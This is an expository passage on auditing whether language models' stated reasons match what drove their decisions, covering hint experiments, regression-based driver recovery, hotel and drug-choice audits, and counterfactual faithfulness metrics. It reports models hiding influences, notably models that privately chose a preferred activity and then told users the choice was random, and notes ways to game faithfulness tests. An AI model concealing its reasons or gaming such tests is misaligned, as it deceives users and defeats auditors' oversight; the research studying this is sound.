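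Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have confused unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any explanation in words has to compress a complicated computation, so it may accurately describe part of the basis for an answer and omit the rest. To test this, they sampled 128 answers to each question and measured how often at least one of k answers that followed the hint also mentioned it.

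When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 such answers. For two small Llama models, the chance was below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra answers made little difference for any of the three models.

Zaman and Srivastava interpret the steep rise for the professor's opinion as a sign of incompleteness. But if Gemma mentioned the hint in only 13% of its answers, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.87^16) of at least one mention in 16 answers. Mention rates close to zero could likewise explain the flat curves. More sampling therefore shows that a model can sometimes report a hint, but not why it usually doesn't. The judge model that counted the mentions was also unreliable, finding only 31% of the actual mentions.

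Their other experiment gives better support for partial faithfulness. It separates an influence that reaches the answer through the written reasoning from one that bypasses it. Let x be the question, c the model's reasoning about it, and x_h and c_h the same two texts when the prompt includes a hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

`direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)`

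`indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)`

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, but with the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, that reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three models on all three question sets, even though it never mentioned the professor.

A loan auditor could take the remark about debt that the model wrote for the informal application, attach it to the formal one, and see whether denials increase. If they do, the informal style influenced the verdict partly through the remark. The method requires a schema that puts the reason before the verdict.

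Models sometimes leave out an influence even when they have room to mention it. The models in *Biases in the Blind Spot* wrote whole passages rather than five-word reasons, and could easily have added a clause about tone. Young notes that in the hint experiments by Chen and colleagues, reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. An auditor using a short reason field can ask for every factor that mattered, or ask directly whether writing style played a part.

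If the model then falsely says that style played no part, lack of space can't explain the error, but the model may still be unaware of the influence. The passers-by in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study also denied that position had affected them, and most were probably sincere. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model may similarly intend to be unbiased and be unable to tell that it has failed. They also suggest that training may have penalized admissions of bias, which could teach a model to leave them out.

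Comparing a model's hidden reasoning with its visible answer can help distinguish whether the model lacked access to an influence or concealed it. If the applicant's style appears in the hidden reasoning as a mark against her, the model had that information when it wrote its reason. Young found that models acknowledged hints more often in hidden reasoning than in visible answers, which counts against a general lack of access. The finding is weaker evidence of concealment, because a short answer omits most of the reasoning and may omit the hint for that reason alone.

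A stated reason that contradicts the model's hidden reasoning is stronger evidence than an omission. In the activities experiment, some models indicated in their reasoning that they were deliberately choosing the activity they preferred, then told the user that the choice was random. The shortness of the answer doesn't explain this contradiction well, and neither does a lack of access to the reason for the choice.

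This comparison requires the original hidden text, but companies often release only a summary. Betley and colleagues examined both the original text and the summaries for Claude Opus 4.8 in the giraffe-style estimates. The summaries sometimes included an acknowledgment of the donation's influence that was missing from the original reasoning, and sometimes omitted the original's claims of honesty. An auditor who relied on the summaries would have thought the model more candid than it was.

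Researchers can also test for concealment by varying how awkward the influence would be to admit. Results so far are mixed. Hao and colleagues found that models disclosed a plausible inserted motive far more often than a hateful one, as expected if models conceal awkward influences. But in a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a harmful hint gives the model something to argue against, while a helpful one can be used in the solution without comment.

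## Comparing the named reason with weights recovered from many choices

An omission test can show that writing style sways a model's loan decisions, but not whether style matters more than debt, the factor the model named. To compare their influence, an auditor varies several factors at once, writing many applications in which debt, income, employment and style change at random. The auditor then collects the verdicts and fits a *regression*, a formula that predicts the verdict from the factors. The regression gives each factor a weight, which the auditor compares with the model's stated reasons.

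Varying the factors at random lets the regression separate their effects. Real applicants with large debts might also tend to write less formally, and a model that responded only to debt would then seem to respond to style as well. If the auditor sets debt and style independently, any remaining link between them is due to chance.

### From choices to a revealed driver

Suppose a model must choose between two drugs, A and B. The prompt describes each as low, medium or high in efficacy, safety, adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment) and durability. The auditor codes these levels as −1, 0 and 1, and subtracts B's level from A's for each attribute. A difference of +2 in safety, for example, means A is high and B is low.

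A *logistic regression* multiplies each difference by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum, s, into the probability that the model chooses A:

`s = intercept + sum of (weight × difference)`

`P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))`

The intercept measures any tendency to choose A when the drugs are equal on every attribute. Assume that it is zero, and that the model's earlier choices produced these weights:

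| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Safety | High | Low | +2 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Adherence | Low | High | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Durability | Medium | High | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.7, so the probability of choosing A is about 0.85. Safety contributes most to that choice, which makes it the revealed driver, but the model answers "A. Efficacy."

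Efficacy has the largest weight per step, so "efficacy" would be a good answer to a question about the model's choices in general. Safety mattered more in this choice because A is two steps safer than B but only one step more effective. If the drugs were equally safe, the sum would fall to −0.1 and the model would slightly favour B. If they were equally effective, the sum would fall only to 0.5, and the model would still choose A about 62% of the time.

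### Named attributes and revealed drivers

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) applied this method to choices between drugs, public policies and software. The options had four attributes, each with three levels, and each option was better than its rival on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The prompt set a broad goal, such as the best five-year outcome for patients, and the model had to decide how to weigh the attributes.

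They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one setting with little or no hidden reasoning and another with more. The models had to answer in a single line, giving the letter of their choice and then the most important attribute, so the stated reason was only a word or two long.

For each theme, model and setting, Freedman and Toni fitted a separate regression to answers on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. They counterbalanced the options, varied the order of the attributes, and sampled each version three times. This gave 4,800 answers for fitting each regression and 1,200 for testing it.

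| Theme | Choices that the regression predicted | Named attribute matched the revealed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The weights capture something about how the models choose. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted only 69.2% of the choices, and one that just counted each option's advantages predicted 63.4%. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models behave as if they had local, probabilistic priorities but can only partly report them.

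The named attribute matched the revealed driver 85.2% of the time for GPT-5-mini with more reasoning on policy, and 36.8% of the time for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning on software. In all three themes, more reasoning raised the match for three of the four models and lowered it for Ministral. Ministral's choices also became harder to predict, so the driver estimated by its regression was less reliable. Reasoning may not have caused these changes, because Ministral's two settings were separately trained versions of the model.

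Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a new conversation, to score how decisive every attribute was, from 0 to 1. Among attributes on which the options differed, the one with the highest score matched the revealed driver 61.3% of the time, almost the same rate as the single named attribute. Limiting models to one named factor therefore doesn't explain the mismatch well.

The scores were more consistent than the named attributes. Across different versions and samples of the same problem, two sets of scores had the same top attribute 68.7% of the time, while two direct answers named the same attribute 62.4% of the time. But the scores were no closer to the revealed driver, so an auditor shouldn't treat a reason as accurate just because the model repeats it.

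As a check, Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named it in at most 0.3% of answers, and the regression identified it as the driver in at most 1.6%. These rates suggest that the models weren't choosing or naming attributes at random. They are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense alone rules out border thickness as a reason for prescribing a drug.

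### How much of the gap comes from scoring

The contrast between 80.4% and 61.0% exaggerates how often the models misreport their reasons. For these figures, Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most favoured the option the regression *predicted*, even if the model chose the other one.

In the drug example, the regression predicts that the model will choose A because of safety. Suppose the model chooses B on one run and names durability, a real advantage of B, as its reason. The answer counts as a mismatch, although safety can't be the reason for choosing the less safe drug.

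The prediction was wrong for 19.6% of answers. If models never cite an advantage of the option they reject, all of those answers count as mismatches. The match rate among the correctly predicted answers is then 61.0/80.4, or 76%.

Even 76% is less impressive than it sounds, because an option often has few advantages to name. If low, medium and high were equally likely, each option would have exactly one advantage in 24% of the problems. A model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match the driver 59% of the time if it always chose the option with more advantages, and 77% of the time if its choices were unrelated to the number of advantages.

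Match rates also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. For GPT-5-nano on software, the same correction gives a match rate of 43%, well below what random naming would produce. That model seems to have regularly named something other than the factor that drove its choices. For GPT-5-mini on policy, the corrected rate is 96%.

In a separate test, where models chose between cybersecurity plans for a hospital, Freedman and Toni defined the driver more fairly, as the attribute that most favoured the option the model had chosen. It matched the named attribute 64.4% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 56.0% for Qwen3-14B, while the regressions predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of their choices. The scoring problem therefore can't explain the whole gap, but each plan had six attributes, which made the driver harder to match.

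Near ties are also a problem, because regression weights are estimates and a modest error can cause a correct reason to be counted as a mismatch. In the drug example, safety contributes 1.8 and efficacy 1.2, a *margin* of 0.6. If the weight of safety were 0.55 instead of 0.9, its contribution would be 1.1 and efficacy would become the driver. Even with perfect weights, the difference between contributions of 1.21 and 1.20 would hardly matter to anyone reading the reason.

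Freedman and Toni sorted the answers by margin, using the driver of the chosen option. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of answers in the quarter with the smallest margins and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Many mismatches therefore occurred when the margin was small. But the 11.0% may make the models look better than they are, because the margin tends to be large when the chosen option has only one advantage, which leaves little else to name.

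To see whether the remaining disagreements mattered, Freedman and Toni edited the problems. They took 314 cases, from three combinations of model and theme, in which the model had named something other than the driver. The table shows how often each edit changed the model's choice:

| Edit | Applied to the revealed driver | Applied to the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute from the prompt | 59.2% | 36.0% |
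| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

In these cases, the verdict depended on the revealed driver more often than on the attribute the model named. But the named attribute sometimes mattered too, since editing it changed about a third of the choices. Some of those choices would probably have changed without the edit. Across the main study, two answers to the same problem differed in their choice about 27% of the time when the layout or just the random draw differed. Random changes affect both columns, so they are unlikely to explain the large difference between the columns.

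### Stated reasons in a hotel audit

In the preprint *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) compared weights and reasons in a more realistic task. Two of the three work for a travel company that provided the computing resources.

Baig and colleagues asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels to a business traveller, a family on a budget or an environmentally minded couple. The design included 3,024 sets of hotels, with random ratings, prices and other details. The models had to answer in JSON, naming the chosen hotel in one field and giving a reason of one or two sentences in the next. The researchers put the choice first to record it before the model could rationalise it.

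They measured each detail's influence by its *average marginal component effect*, the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes from one level to another and the rest stay fixed. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) credits this measure to Hainmueller and colleagues. Because the levels are random, an auditor can estimate the effect by comparing how often the model chooses options with each level.

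With five hotels, the average chance of selection is 20%. The effects that Baig and colleagues report imply a chance of about 6% for a hotel rated 3.9, 16% for one rated 4.3 and 38% for one rated 4.7. The full results, averaged across the models, were:

| Attribute and comparison | Effect on selection | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating, 4.7 against 3.9 | +31.6 points | 35.7% |
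| Price, $249 against $129 | −30.0 points | 33.8% |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 points | 13.1% |
| Number of reviews, 2,100 against 45 | +8.3 points | 9.4% |
| List position, fifth against first | −3.7 points | 4.1% |
| Chain instead of independent | −1.8 points | 2.0% |
| Latest review, 3 days old against 11 months | +1.6 points | 1.7% |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 points | 0.1% |

The last column divides each attribute's largest effect by the sum of all eight, ignoring the signs.

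Baig and colleagues then counted how often each attribute's keywords appeared in 35,223 stated reasons. For each model, they ranked the attributes once by number of mentions and once by influence on its choices, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, with a median of about 0.69.

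A model can get a similar score without describing any particular choice well. Suppose it praises the rating and price of every hotel it recommends and mentions nothing else. If its attributes had the same order of influence as in the table, its rank correlation would be 0.76, higher than the median. The correlation shows that models tend to mention attributes that matter overall, but it doesn't test whether a reason fits the choice it accompanies.

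Baig and colleagues emphasise that models used list position without mentioning it. Position accounted for 4.1% of the total influence but appeared in at most 0.7% of any model's reasons. Most of this influence seems to come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured the hotel listed first by about 26 points. If all twelve models counted equally, Gemini would account for roughly three-quarters of the first hotel's average advantage. Most of the other models were almost unaffected by position, so their reasons left out little by not mentioning it.

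The opposite pattern appeared with brand. One model mentioned it in up to 55% of its reasons, although chain affiliation accounted for only 2.0% of the influence across the panel. This compares one model's reasons with the average of twelve models' choices, and that model may have given brand more weight than the others. A keyword count also can't distinguish "I chose it because it is independent" from "this independent hotel has the best rating".

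The number of reviews is a better example of an omission. It had a fairly large average effect of 8.3 points, yet it rarely appeared in the models' stated reasons.

In a smaller test with 189 sets of hotels, the schema put the reason before the choice. This changed the average effects by at most 0.8 points. As in Devasier's comparison of field orders, similar averages could hide changes in individual verdicts. The test also doesn't show whether reasons written before the choice were more faithful.

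Baig and colleagues gave each of 108 sets of hotels to eleven of the models five times, with a different random seed each time and the temperature at 0.7. Eight models made the same choice all five times for every set. The lack of random variation across these 4,320 answers raises doubts about the data.

Baig and colleagues treat this result as evidence of consistency. Very strong preferences could produce it, but with random ratings and prices, we would expect at least a few close choices. Software that reused stored answers or ignored the temperature setting would produce the same pattern. Repeated answers wouldn't necessarily bias the average effects, but it is safer to treat the audit's figures as provisional until someone replicates it.

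### When researchers choose the weights

Common sense is often enough to guess a correct reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders did. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 fictional agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each agent had random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then used logistic regression to recover the weights behind each model's new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report those weights.

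The reported weights correlated with the recovered weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the trained models' accuracy. The trained models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their earlier choices, because those weren't in the conversation.

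When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights for half of the agents, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues put the highest correlation yet observed in people at about 0.80.

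These results show that models can report some of their weights when asked for all of them, but a short reason given after a verdict may still omit the important ones. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open how the models do this. Training on the choices might have separately taught a model to describe the preferences, without giving it any ability to examine its own decisions.

A model can also learn to make the intended choices before it can accurately report the weights behind them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices and compared two saved versions. In the earlier version, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. In the later version, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, though the researchers had never trained the model to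 report its weights.

Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about equally well, but their reports never became as accurate. The 4B and 8B models' reports even correlated negatively with the weights they used, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. An auditor therefore can't infer from a model's consistent choices that its stated reasons are accurate.

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for an internal difference between models that report their reasons accurately and models that don't. They trained 32 pairs of models, one accurate and one inaccurate in each pair, and estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate models, where their average similarity was 0.34, than in the inaccurate ones, where it was 0.08. This suggests that accurate reports can draw on the same learned information as the choices.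 However, the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are inaccurate.

### What the regression can miss

Plunkett and colleagues knew that a weighted sum had produced the choices in their training data. Nobody knows whether an ordinary model chooses between drugs or loans this way. If it doesn't, the regression can identify the wrong factor, and an accurate stated reason then counts as a mistake.

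Freedman and Toni tested two alternatives to their main regression. One gave separate weights to one-step and two-step differences, and the other estimated a probability for each combination of differences. The driver they identified still matched the named attribute between 60.5% and 61.0% of the time. Any two of the three methods identified the same driver in 93% to 96% of cases in the main themes. The overall gap therefore doesn't depend on the exact formula.

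However, all three methods use only the differences between the options, so they treat a step from low to medium safety the same as a step from medium to high. Suppose a model rejects drugs with low safety, ignores safety otherwise, and chooses the more effective of the remaining drugs. Across many choices, the regression might give safety a weight of 1.0 and efficacy a weight of 0.8.

Suppose that drug A is high in both safety and efficacy, drug B is medium in both, and they do not otherwise differ. The regression attributes the choice to safety. But both drugs are safe enough to pass the model's rule, so efficacy decided the choice. A model that answered "A. Efficacy." would be right, but the test would mark it wrong. To detect such a rule, the auditor would need a regression that includes each option's actual safety level.

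Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) used a method that allows for several decision strategies, and compared the strategy inferred from each person's choices with that person's own account. Accuracy varied widely, but participants were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. A study that assumed everyone used the same kind of weighted sum might have misjudged people who correctly described a different strategy.

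A regression can predict a language model's answers well without describing how the model produced them. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) used a regression that accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores Gemini 2.0 gave job candidates. The paper says Gemini behaved *as if* it were adding up weighted attributes, but explicitly avoids assuming that it worked this way internally.

Auditors can use rules instead of weights, which helps when a text doesn't come with a ready-made list of attributes. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, did this for models that label text as harmful or harmless. Their software extracts the considerations for and against each verdict, then merges them into general rules. A consideration might be that a request mentions weapons but concerns a video game. Across two models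 and seven datasets, the rules reproduced between 57% and 98% of the verdicts. Rules near the low end of that range are a poor standard for judging the model's stated reasons.

The result also depends on how the auditor measures an attribute. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied people who chose between AI responses and gave reasons. Their reasons were more closely associated with how well they thought a response did on the named attribute than with measured features of the text. An auditor who measured the formality of loan applications by counting contractions could similarly misjudge a model's stated reason. The model might respond to formality in a broader sense and report it accurately, but the regression would find that contractions had little effect.

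Even a correct average can mislead about individual decisions. Suppose a model is 5 points less likely to choose a hotel that belongs to a chain for six travellers out of ten, and 20 points more likely to choose it for the other four. The average effect is +5 points, although the effect is negative for most travellers. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) makes the same point about surveys, where an average effect can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference.

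Baig and colleagues found a milder version of this. The models' penalty for chains was largest for the environmentally minded couple and disappeared for the business traveller. If a model cites a hotel's independence when advising the couple, the average penalty across all travellers understates how relevant that reason was.

When a particular verdict matters, the auditor can use the regression to choose which counterfactual edits to run. In the drug example, if safety determined the choice, making the drugs equally safe should change it more often than making them equally effective.

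## How the length and form of a reason change its faithfulness score

Freedman and Toni asked models to name a single attribute, while Baig and colleagues let them write one or two sentences. A longer reason has more room for the factor that decided the verdict, but also for factors that made no difference. Scores from reasons of different lengths are therefore hard to compare. Asking for a reason at all can also change the verdict.

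### Asking for a reason can change the verdict

Asking for a reason can affect the verdict even when the model gives the verdict first, because the request is already in the prompt when the model answers.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested how 20 models chose between two gambles under three prompts. One prompt told the model to answer only "A" or "B", another also asked for a brief one-sentence explanation, and the third asked for an answer with a brief mathematical explanation. They built the questions from three pairs of gambles. One pair offered an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and a mirror-image version turned the winnings into losses. Some questions stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. They asked each model 324 questions, ten times each.

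Ge and colleagues compared the models with an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff, and so would gamble on the 5,000, which is worth 4,000 on average. Most models' choices moved closer to the agent's when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but often moved away again when they were asked for a calculation. These changes were larger in conversational models than in those trained for mathematical reasoning. Unlike most models, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the agent's choices with both kinds of explanation.

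Four of the seven main reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made similar choices under all three prompts. Two others chose differently only when the prompt asked for a calculation.

Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may respond to the request for a calculation by writing more without reasoning better. The comparison with the agent also depends on very small differences in average value. In one pair, the options were a 33% chance of 100 and a 34% chance of 96, worth 33 and 32.64 on average. A model that picked the second would give up only 0.36 on average but would still count as departing from the agent. There were only three pairs of gambles, so the pattern may not hold for other decisions.

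The study also does not show whether asking for an explanation, or writing one, changed the choices. The prompts mentioned the choice before the explanation, but Ge and colleagues did not test the two orders separately. A model that wrote out a calculation before choosing could have picked the wrong option because of an arithmetic mistake.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared explanations given before and after a choice. Three models answered as American residents with a given political party and housing situation, and rated their support for affordable housing close to home and further away. They gave a choice alone, a choice and then a brief explanation, or a brief explanation and then a choice. For each model, each explanation format allowed 360 comparisons with the choice-only answers.

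When the explanation came before the choice, between 20.6% and 35.3% of answers differed from the choice-only answers, depending on the model. When it came after the choice, only 1.4% of Gemma 3's answers differed, but 20.6% of Phi-4's did. Because the software sampled each answer at random, some answers would have differed even if the format had stayed the same. But Gemma 3's 1.4% means its choices varied little from run to run, so chance can't explain why at least a fifth of them changed when the explanation came first.

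The effect of asking for a reason is clearer in a specialised model. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) asked a model to identify the type of 2,000 cells from their gene activity. Adding a line for a rationale to the requested format changed the model's answer in 18.2% of cases, even though the model wrote its answer before the rationale.

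An auditor who adds a reason field to a bank's prompt may therefore collect explanations for verdicts that the bank's own system would not have given. Running the same applications with and without the field would show how often this happens, as long as the auditor allows for verdicts that change by chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite evidence that asking for an explanation can make predictions less accurate, as can even adding "Please answer this question".

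### From counting mentions to measuring correlation

Once the prompt is fixed, the auditor can run an omission test. The simplest kind is to insert one word into an application and check whether it appears in the new reason. An edit is *impactful* if the verdict changes and *harmless* if it doesn't.

The *Counterfactual Test*, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses only the impactful edits:

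`score = impactful edits mentioned in the reason / all impactful edits`

The earlier example of the man sweeping outside a "greyish building" fails this test, because "greyish" changed the verdict but did not appear in the explanation. Siegel and colleagues also give an example that passes. The same model had to decide whether a text about a teacher quietening her students in a museum supported the statement that she wanted them to enjoy a field trip. It answered "neutral". When the researchers added "exultantly" before "enjoy", it answered "contradiction" and explained that being quiet conflicts with exultant enjoyment.

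A model can get a perfect score on the Counterfactual Test by copying the whole input into its reason. Siegel and colleagues prove this with an imaginary model that picks its verdicts at random and always repeats the input. Its reasons mention every inserted word, including every impactful one, so it scores 100%, but a reader can't tell from them which words mattered.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, noticed a similar loophole in a different test. They asked models to black out the words needed for a verdict, then checked whether the models could still reach a verdict from the remaining text. A model could pass by blacking out the entire text, although they did not see any model do this.

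The *Correlational Counterfactual Test*, from Siegel and colleagues' 2024 paper, closes the loophole by including harmless edits. It also measures each edit's impact, defined as half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible verdicts. In the "greyish" example, "neutral" fell by 93.7 points and "entailment" rose by 93.6, so the impact was about 0.94. The score is the correlation between impact and mention across all edits. It is positive only if reasons mention high-impact words more often than low-impact ones.

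This version also avoids an oddity of the simpler test, which counts a shift from 49% to 51% as impactful because the most probable verdict changes, but not a much larger shift from 1% to 49%.

The correlational test needs the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. In their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues therefore propose the *phi-CCT*, which records impact as a simple yes or no and correlates it with mention. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is called *phi*. Let t be the share of impactful edits that the reasons mention, f the share of harmless edits that they mention, and k the number of impactful edits divided by the number of harmless ones. Then:

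`phi = √k × (t − f) / √((t × k + f) × ((1 − t) × k + 1 − f))`

If reasons mention impactful and harmless edits equally often, t − f is zero and so is phi. Across all the models, datasets and prompts in the study, phi accounted for 92% of the variation in the original correlational score, while the Counterfactual Test accounted for only 9%. Phi is therefore a close substitute for the original score when an auditor has no access to probabilities.

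### Why short reasons can score higher

Phi still depends heavily on length. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 edits to loan applications, and 20 of them change the model's verdict. With short reasons, the model mentions 30% of those 20 edits and 5% of the others. With long reasons, it mentions 80% and 40%.

Of 20 impactful edits and 980 harmless ones, the short reasons mention 6 and 49, while the long reasons mention 16 and 392. Phi is about 0.15 for the short reasons and 0.11 for the long ones. The long reasons mention ten more impactful edits, but they score lower because they also mention 343 more harmless ones.

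Now suppose the auditor chooses stronger edits, so that 500 of the 1,000 change the verdict. The mention rates stay the same, but the ranking reverses:

| | Short reasons | Long reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Impactful edits mentioned (the Counterfactual Test score) | 30% | 80% |
| Harmless edits mentioned | 5% | 40% |
| Phi, 20 impactful edits in 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Phi, 500 impactful edits in 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

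The model generates its reasons the same way in both cases, so only the auditor's choice of edits changes which length looks more faithful.

Siegel and colleagues' other new measure, *F-AUROC*, is meant to remove this dependence. The auditor asks the same model for reasons of several lengths and plots each length as a point, with f on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical one. In the example, the points are (0.05, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8). The auditor adds two more points for reasons that mention nothing, (0, 0), and reasons that mention everything, (1, 1), then joins them with straight lines. F-AUROC is the area underneath:

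`0.0075 + 0.1925 + 0.54 = 0.74`

Each number is the area under one of the three line segments. A score of 0.5 means the reasons carry no information about which edits mattered, and 1 means they separate impactful from harmless edits perfectly. If there are more than two lengths, the auditor draws the line through the outermost points and ignores any that fall below it. The share of impactful edits does not affect the score, which is 0.74 whether there are 20 impactful edits or 500.

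A model gets a higher F-AUROC if it can write both short and long reasons. With the short reasons alone, the area would be 0.625, and with the long ones alone it would be 0.70. Counting both makes sense for comparing what models can do, but it may overrate a system that never uses the longer format. If the bank's schema allows only five words, its applicants don't benefit from the model's ability to write better long reasons.

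F-AUROC and phi are both unreliable when few edits are impactful. In the first version of the example, the 30% rate for short reasons comes from 6 mentions out of 20. Three more mentions would raise phi to 0.24, and three fewer would lower it to 0.06, so a difference between 0.15 and 0.11 could easily be due to chance. Chance can also inflate F-AUROC, because its line follows the highest points and ignores the low ones.

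Siegel and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a model whose mentions are unrelated to impact can't score above zero on either correlational test or above 0.5 on F-AUROC. They concede that this rules out only the simplest ways of gaming the tests. Their edits always insert adjectives or adverbs, so a model could raise its score by learning to fill its explanations with such words, without explaining anything better.

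### The trend across 75 models

To compare the measures, Siegel and colleagues made 20,000 edits to each of three datasets. In the first, the model decides whether a text supports a statement. In the second, it answers common-sense questions with five options, and in the third, it picks which of two sentences defies common sense. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and kept only the 5% of edits that another language model rated most natural. They set the temperature to zero to avoid random changes in the model's answers.

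The instruction-tuned models wrote explanations under five length settings: "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive", "very comprehensive" and no instruction about length. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, concise explanations scored higher than comprehensive ones on both correlational tests. Few edits changed the model's verdict, as in the first version of the loan example. On the common-sense sentences, where the gap in scores was largest, only 1.4% of edits did.

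Length also distorted a comparison between models with and without instruction tuning. The 34 models without it imitated explanations written by people, which were shorter than the instruction-tuned models' explanations on two datasets and longer on the common-sense questions. The instruction-tuned models got a higher phi on the common-sense questions, while the other models got a higher phi on the dataset about whether a text supports a statement. In both cases, the group with the shorter explanations appeared more faithful. Siegel and colleagues found that the two kinds of model often fell at different points on the same trade-off curve between t and f, so much of the apparent difference in faithfulness was a difference in wordiness.

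Model size had a more robust effect. Within each family, larger instruction-tuned models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones. Larger Qwen 2.5 models could mention more of the impactful edits without mentioning more of the harmless ones, which length alone can't explain. Faithfulness also rose with task accuracy under every measure, and tracked it most closely under F-AUROC.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar trend for explanations in which the model edits the input to change its own verdict. Each doubling in model size went with a 12-point increase in how often the verdict changed. The larger models did not succeed just by rewriting more, since their edits were not much longer or broader. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests whether explanations help predict a model's other answers, found that the link with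 size did not hold above a modest level of capability. The benefit of scale may therefore depend on what the test measures.

Siegel and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation for their trend. Ordinary common-sense tasks may have one natural way to reach the right answer. A capable model is likely to use it, and a model trained to write plausible explanations is likely to describe it. The explanation would then be accurate even if the model had no access to how it had decided. The trend may not extend to decisions actually based on something people would disapprove of, such as an applicant's ethnicity.

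Inserting adjectives and adverbs can't show whether a model depends on a noun, a number or the order of the sentences. Changing one word at a time also misses factors that are each enough to produce the same verdict. If an applicant has heavy debts and no job, and either is enough for a denial, changing one leaves the verdict at "deny", so the test would classify a decisive factor as having no effect.

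Word matching also causes errors, although the software recognises different forms of the same word. If the inserted word is "casual" and the stated reason is that the letter is too "informal", the software counts an omission. If the reason includes a statement that the casual tone is irrelevant, the software counts a mention. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but their early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

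### Reasons of a single word

Limiting a reason to one word stops it from scoring well by listing everything, but one word may be too little to explain the verdict. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) studied one-word reasons and tried to improve them through training.

The study used two models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, and three tasks, including labeling short social media posts as positive or negative. The model gave a verdict, then explained it in one of three styles. In the *attribution* style, it named the most important word. In the *redaction* style, it copied the text with that word blacked out. In the *counterfactual* style, it changed one word so that the verdict should reverse. The researchers then applied the edit, asked for a new verdict in a separate conversation, and counted the explanation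 as faithful if the verdict changed.

To create training examples, they blacked out each word of a text in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's original verdict fell:

`influence of a word = P(verdict | full text) − P(verdict | text without the word)`

The most influential word became the reference answer for the attribution style and the basis for the other two styles. The words that the 7B model had originally named reversed its verdict on 12.4% of 1,000 posts, compared with 34.2% for the most influential words. For the 13B model, the figures were 13.4% and 30.4%.

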